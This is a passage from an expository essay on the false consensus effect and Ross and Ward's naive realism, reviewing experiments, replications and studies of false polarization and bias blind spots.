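A second experiment avoids most of the difficulty about prior knowledge. Students said whether they agreed with the statement that criticism hurt them terribly, and estimated what percentage of people would agree. They then saw the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random, and estimated again. Students whose answer differed from the other student's now knew of one person who agreed and one who disagreed, and it should not have mattered which of the two was themselves. Yet among these students, those who agreed with the statement gave an average estimate of 59 per cent, and those who disagreed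 47. They also expected the other student's estimate to follow that student's own answer, a tendency they did not correct in themselves.

In a third experiment, Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and told them about one, then three, then 20 participants who had supposedly all agreed to wear the sign. At the start, students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates of agreement about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. After 20 unanimous cases, the gap was still 15 points, although one's own choice should then make a difference of less than 5. This was partly because the students made too little use of information about other people. Even those willing to wear the sign estimated agreement at only 67 per cent, whereas the urn formula gives 95. Another group, asked to imagine drawing 20 blue chips from an urn, gave a much closer estimate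 of 84 per cent.

Together these experiments are good evidence that some error remains. They are less conclusive about its source, because students who gave different answers may also have had different friends, and so different evidence, before they came to the laboratory.

### Replications and later evidence

By 1985, Brian Mullen and colleagues had combined 115 tests from 23 studies. Zubrod and colleagues report that the effect was highly significant and moderate in size, and that it varied with the number of choices people made and with whether they chose before or after estimating. Mullen's analysis, which came four years before Dawes's objection, established that the gap was common but could not show that it was an error.

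Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) retested 28 published findings with preregistered methods in *Many Labs 2*, and the false consensus effect was among those that replicated. In the American survey *Twin-2K-500* (2025), about 2,000 adults gave their views on ten policies, including a carbon tax and increased deportations, and estimated public support for each. Strong supporters of a policy gave estimates about 30 points higher than strong opponents, and 32 points higher when asked again in a later wave. The gap was only about 14 or 15 points among people with milder views. These gaps alone are not evidence of faulty reasoning, for the reason Dawes gave.

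Another study did look for the error Krueger and Clement had measured. *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* reports that in a sample of 1,005 people, liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated agreement within their own political group, conservatives most and liberals least. The 2014 study had found that liberals underestimated it.

The result can also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *False Consensus About False Consensus*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013) asked 104 people about ten characteristics, including whether they had lacked money for food in the past year. Some participants estimated how many people had each characteristic, some how many did not, and some both. When asked how many people had lacked money, those who had lacked it themselves gave lower estimates than those who had not, the reverse of false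 consensus. The usual effect appeared when participants estimated how many had not lacked money or gave both percentages. Ross and colleagues had asked for both percentages, a format that usually produces the effect.

Galesic and colleagues think that people answer by recalling the adults they meet and overlooking some of them. Participants' estimates for the country closely followed their estimates for their own social circle (a correlation of .89), as expected if friends are a biased sample. Two works from 2026 develop this idea. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* stresses that a person's contacts are a skewed sample even before the person judges them. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* presents a model in which simulated people observe only their contacts, who tend to share their opinions, and adjust what they see according to what they already expected.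 In such a model, supporters and opponents can reach different estimates without giving their own opinion any special weight. Skewed contacts do not explain Gilovich's results, because changing the wording of a question does not change anyone's friends.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) had 73 people alternate between making choices and predicting someone else's, and found no significant sign of their own preferences in their predictions. The largest of the eight correlations was .20, but a sample of 73 would often miss a correlation of that size. The task also asked what one other person valued, whereas the 1977 studies asked how common a choice was.

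### What the 1977 paper cites

The references in the 1977 paper place it within attribution research. They include Heider's 1958 book, Jones and Harris's experiment with the Castro essays, and Jones and Nisbett's 1972 chapter, along with older work on how people project their own traits onto others. Ichheiser, Asch and Lewin are missing. Heider had cited Ichheiser, so an indirect influence is possible, but the paper contains no evidence of one.

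Asch's absence is the most striking, because the explanation about filling in missing details is so close to his 1940 argument about politicians. Students who imagine different interviewers are judging different objects, just as Asch's students were. Ross's group cited Asch's study in 1995, but the 1977 paper has only a similar idea, which may not have come from him.

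## Ross and Ward's three tenets and the evidence for them

Ross and Ward's chapter came five years after Griffin and Ross had used the term "naive realism". It is on pages 103–135 of *Values and Knowledge*, which Reed, Turiel and Brown (1996) edited for the Jean Piaget Society's symposium series. Five of the book's seven chapters began as plenary addresses at the society's 1993 meeting in Philadelphia, and Ross and Ward's may have been one of them.

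### How the tenets fit together

Ross and Ward put the tenets in the first person, as the beliefs of someone who holds them. In substance they are:

1. I see things and events as they are, and my attitudes, preferences and priorities follow from a dispassionate, unbiased grasp of the evidence.
2. Other reasonable people will generally share my reactions and opinions, provided they have the same information and have considered it with an open mind.
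3. If someone does not share my views, there are three possible reasons. They may have had different information, they may be too lazy or irrational to get from the evidence to a sound conclusion, or ideology, self-interest or something similar may be biasing them.

The first tenet covers opinions as well as eyesight, so it is a much stronger claim than that one's senses work. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross remark that people's confidence about physical objects seldom causes anything worse than an argument over the thermostat, but the same confidence about politics causes more serious trouble.

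The other two tenets follow from this. If the facts alone produced my opinion, I should expect reasonable people who know those facts to agree with me. Anyone who disagrees must then be uninformed, reasoning badly or biased.

The first tenet treats priorities, as well as facts, as something the evidence settles. The argument needs this because a person can be sure of the facts about a risky job and still think that sensible people could either take it or turn it down. The tenet also rules out in advance two explanations for disagreement: that I am the one who is uninformed or biased, and that reasonable people can construe the same facts differently.

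### One dispute, three explanations

Ruth wanted her street closed to cars, and as soon as Carl shouted at the meeting, she decided he was muddled and selfish. Suppose instead that she is more patient and first assumes he hasn't seen the accident figures. Ross and Ward attach a remedy to this explanation. If the other person is reasonable, they write, "the sharing or pooling of information should lead us to reach agreement" (quoted in Gehlbach, Fletcher and Robinson, *Naiver Realism*, 2023). So Ruth gives Carl the figures, and he reads them and still opposes the plan.

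She now supposes that he hasn't thought it through, so she takes him through the argument that fewer cars would mean fewer accidents and a safer street. Carl accepts every step and still objects. The only explanation she has left is bias. He owns a car, and Ruth concludes that he would oppose any plan that made him walk. More argument seems pointless because she expects him to twist whatever she says, so she starts collecting signatures to outvote him.

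Ross and Ward did not claim that everyone tries the explanations in this order, but Ross described a similar progression in discussing dialogue groups. The Association for Psychological Science reports him saying that people expect their opponents to agree once they have heard how things really are, and infer bias if the opponents still disagree.

Ruth's first guess was nearly right, but she was the one who lacked information. She offered Carl facts without asking him for any, so she still doesn't know that his mother lives with him and cannot walk to the next street.

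In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people notice such gaps. They asked 1,261 American adults whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and one set of arguments. About 55 per cent of the control group recommended merging, compared with roughly 88 per cent of those who read only the case for it and 23 per cent of those who read only the case against. The people with half the arguments rated their information as no less adequate than the control group did, and were slightly more confident in their recommendations. On average, they estimated that about two thirds of people would make the same choice.

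Some participants then read the missing arguments. Most kept their first recommendation, but enough changed their minds to bring both groups' recommendations close to the control group's. Sharing information therefore worked quite well, as a naive realist would expect, though no participant had a personal stake in the outcome.

### Tapping songs and naming games

In a 1990 dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to recognize about 50 per cent of the songs, but the listeners recognized only three out of 120, or 2.5 per cent. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, and find it hard to imagine hearing only a series of knocks, as the listener does.

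Newton's tapping study shows that people can mistake something they have supplied themselves for something anyone could hear. It is weaker evidence that people expect others with the same information to agree with them, because the tappers knew the song's title and the listeners did not. Newton's percentages also don't show whether the tappers thought less of the listeners for failing.

Ross and Ward also used an experiment on construal that Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Ross did not publish in full until 2004. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Dormitory advisers had picked students they thought especially likely to cooperate or to defect. The experimenters told some players that this was the "Wall Street Game" and others that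 it was the "Community Game", but kept the rules the same.

About two thirds of the players cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, and about one third in the Wall Street Game. Students with a reputation for cooperating did so no more often than those with a reputation for defecting. The advisers had expected reputation to matter a great deal and the name very little. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, had a similar outcome.

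Players inferred from the name what sort of occasion this was, much as Asch's readers inferred from an author's name what sort of rebellion to imagine. The advisers overlooked this in their predictions. But the fundamental attribution error could explain their mistake just as well as naive realism, since the name is part of the situation and they were relying on personality. To show naive realism in the players, the experimenters would have had to ask them whether they realized that the game could look different to someone else.

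### What partisans believe about each other

In the summer of 1989, Robinson and colleagues gave 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups a questionnaire describing six women who had decided to have an abortion. Three of the cases invited sympathy, such as a pregnancy after rape, and three invited less, such as a pregnancy that threatened a career. The students rated their sympathy for each woman, then estimated the answers that typical pro-choice and pro-life students at Stanford would give.

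| Cases | Actual gap in sympathy | Gap presumed by pro-choice students | Gap presumed by pro-life students |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sympathetic | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Less sympathetic | 2.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| All six | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

False polarization means overestimating how far apart two opposing groups are. Here both groups were wrong about themselves as well as about their opponents. Pro-life students felt more sympathy than either side assumed, and pro-choice students felt less.

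In a second questionnaire, given to a psychology class, all 66 strongly pro-choice students thought that restricting abortion would lead to more deaths from illegal abortions, and so did 82 per cent of the 22 strongly pro-life students. The pro-choice students had guessed that only 25 per cent of the pro-life students would say so. But on questions about possible benefits of restrictions, such as wider use of birth control, the real gap between the two sides was slightly larger than either side predicted, though not significantly so.

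Robinson and colleagues then turned to a criminal case. In 1986 a car killed Michael Griffith, a young Black man, as he fled from a group of white men in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. Twenty-three liberal and 20 conservative students read a summary and judged whether various statements about the case were true. On a scale from 0 (most hostile to Griffith) to 100 (most hostile to his pursuers), the two groups were 9 points apart, but each presumed a gap of about 36. Liberals, and even other conservatives, expected the average conservative to be more favourable to the pursuers than any of the 20 conservatives actually was.

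The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much political ideology had influenced these judgments. Liberals gave themselves an average of 4.2 and conservatives 3.7. When they rated the average liberal or conservative, both groups gave figures between 5.1 and 5.7. They also thought the evidence had influenced other people less than it had influenced them.

This is close to what Ross and Ward would predict, except that the students thought their own side was biased too. The third tenet covers only how people explain disagreement, so it doesn't account for suspicion of allies. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross later offered an explanation. When people wonder whether they are biased, they search their own thoughts, find no bias, and take this as good evidence that there is none. They give less weight to what other people, allies and opponents alike, report about their own thoughts.

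### Too much agreement and too much difference

The same attitude can lead people both to expect agreement and to exaggerate disagreement. These findings are compatible partly because the studies measured different things. In the 1977 studies, participants estimated how many people would make a given choice, while Robinson and colleagues asked participants how far apart two known groups were. Ruth could believe both that 70 per cent of the town supports her plan and that the other 30 per cent are fanatics.

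Robinson and colleagues trace both errors to naive realism, which can also produce them one after the other. Until Ruth learns that Carl objects, she has no reason to think he sees the street differently from her. Once she attributes his objection to selfishness, she expects selfishness to influence his views on parking, buses and the school as well. She thinks his attitude determines how he sees the facts, but that the facts determined her own attitude.

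Which error people make may therefore depend on how publicly they have argued. On abortion, most have heard the other side for years, chiefly from speakers who want to win and seldom mention their doubts. People also hide their doubts from their allies for fear of disapproval, so each side gets a misleading impression of itself too. When nobody has argued about a question, people may not consider that others see it differently unless a researcher asks, and being asked may itself lead them to exaggerate the difference. This explanation is plausible, but Robinson and colleagues proposed it after seeing their results. Both of their studies concerned famous controversies, and a proper test would compare these with questions that few people had debated.

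### Neutral observers and biased opponents

The Howard Beach study included 16 students in the political middle. They presumed a gap of 41 points between liberals and conservatives, slightly more than the partisans did. If people exaggerated differences only because they were in a dispute, these students should have been more accurate than the partisans. Robinson and colleagues had predicted that they would be no more accurate, and concluded that the error comes from how people generally picture partisans.

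Naive realism could still be the cause. A student in the middle disagrees at least mildly with both sides and may think that only moderates see the case clearly. The neutral students did rate ideology as a strong influence on both liberals and conservatives. But a simpler explanation is that everyone at Stanford, including conservatives, shared the same stereotype of a conservative. This would also explain why all three groups were most wrong about conservatives. The researchers could not rule out that some students had even described the most recognizable conservative they could imagine rather than the average one they were asked about.

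Robinson and colleagues accept that their findings are consistent with naive realism but could have another explanation. They reply that a theory of stereotypes would have to be extended considerably to explain how people view their own side, and why they give different reasons for their own opinions than for other people's. The second point is stronger, because people can hold stereotypes about their own groups, but a stereotype of conservatives does not explain why a conservative thinks he is an exception.

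Another objection is that opponents often are biased. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (2026) cites research in which people on the left and on the right interpreted the same scientific data to suit their politics. Allowing for such bias can be good reasoning. In *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (2025), participants found a source more persuasive when it spoke against its known leaning, roughly as they should according to probability theory. If Carl, who drives everywhere, had praised the plan, Ruth would have been right to give his praise more weight than a cyclist's.

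So a person who follows the third tenet will sometimes reach the right answer. For Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, the error is the double standard by which people readily find bias in others and deny it in themselves. The Howard Beach ratings can be used to check for this without deciding who was right about the case. The conservatives rated ideology's influence on themselves at 3.7 on average, but its influence on the average conservative in the study at 5.4. Since they were the conservatives in the study, the two averages would have matched if both sets of ratings had been accurate. The liberals' averages also differed, at 4.2 for themselves and 5.1 for the average liberal. The groups were small, and the ratings can't show whether the students underrated ideology's influence on themselves or overrated its influence on others.

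### The truly fundamental error

Ross eventually decided that the illusion of being more objective than other people mattered more than the error he had named in 1977. In his career retrospective, *From the Fundamental Attribution Error to the Truly Fundamental Attribution Error* (2018), he called this illusion the truly "fundamental attribution error". There is a good case for putting it first, since it can lead to dispositional inferences, much as Jones and Nisbett had suggested in 1972. Ross also made the second tenet more ambitious in 2018: I will be able to persuade reasonable people who disagree with me once I explain what the facts are and what they mean.

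If the illusion helps keep conflicts going, telling people about it should do some good. In *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?*, Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin describe three experiments set in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in which some participants first learned about naive realism. Among them, those with hawkish views became more open to the other side's account. The method's advantage is that the researchers changed people's awareness of the bias directly. But participants who had just read that dismissing opponents is a well-known bias could have guessed which answers would look better.

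Experiments from 2026 bear on the third tenet less directly. Setionago (2026) reports for PsyPost that participants stated their views on topics such as vaccination and policing, then read social media posts opposing them. The more convinced they were that the writer's beliefs were false, the more distress they reported and the more inclined they were to block the writer. Confidence that a belief was merely different did not predict negative emotions. Ross and Ward's account would lead us to expect this, since people would blame the other person's faults for a false belief but not for a difference of taste. But the University of Michigan's *The false and the furious* offers naive realism as only one possible explanation. People may also be upset because false beliefs can do harm, or because it is unsettling when someone denies what seems obvious.
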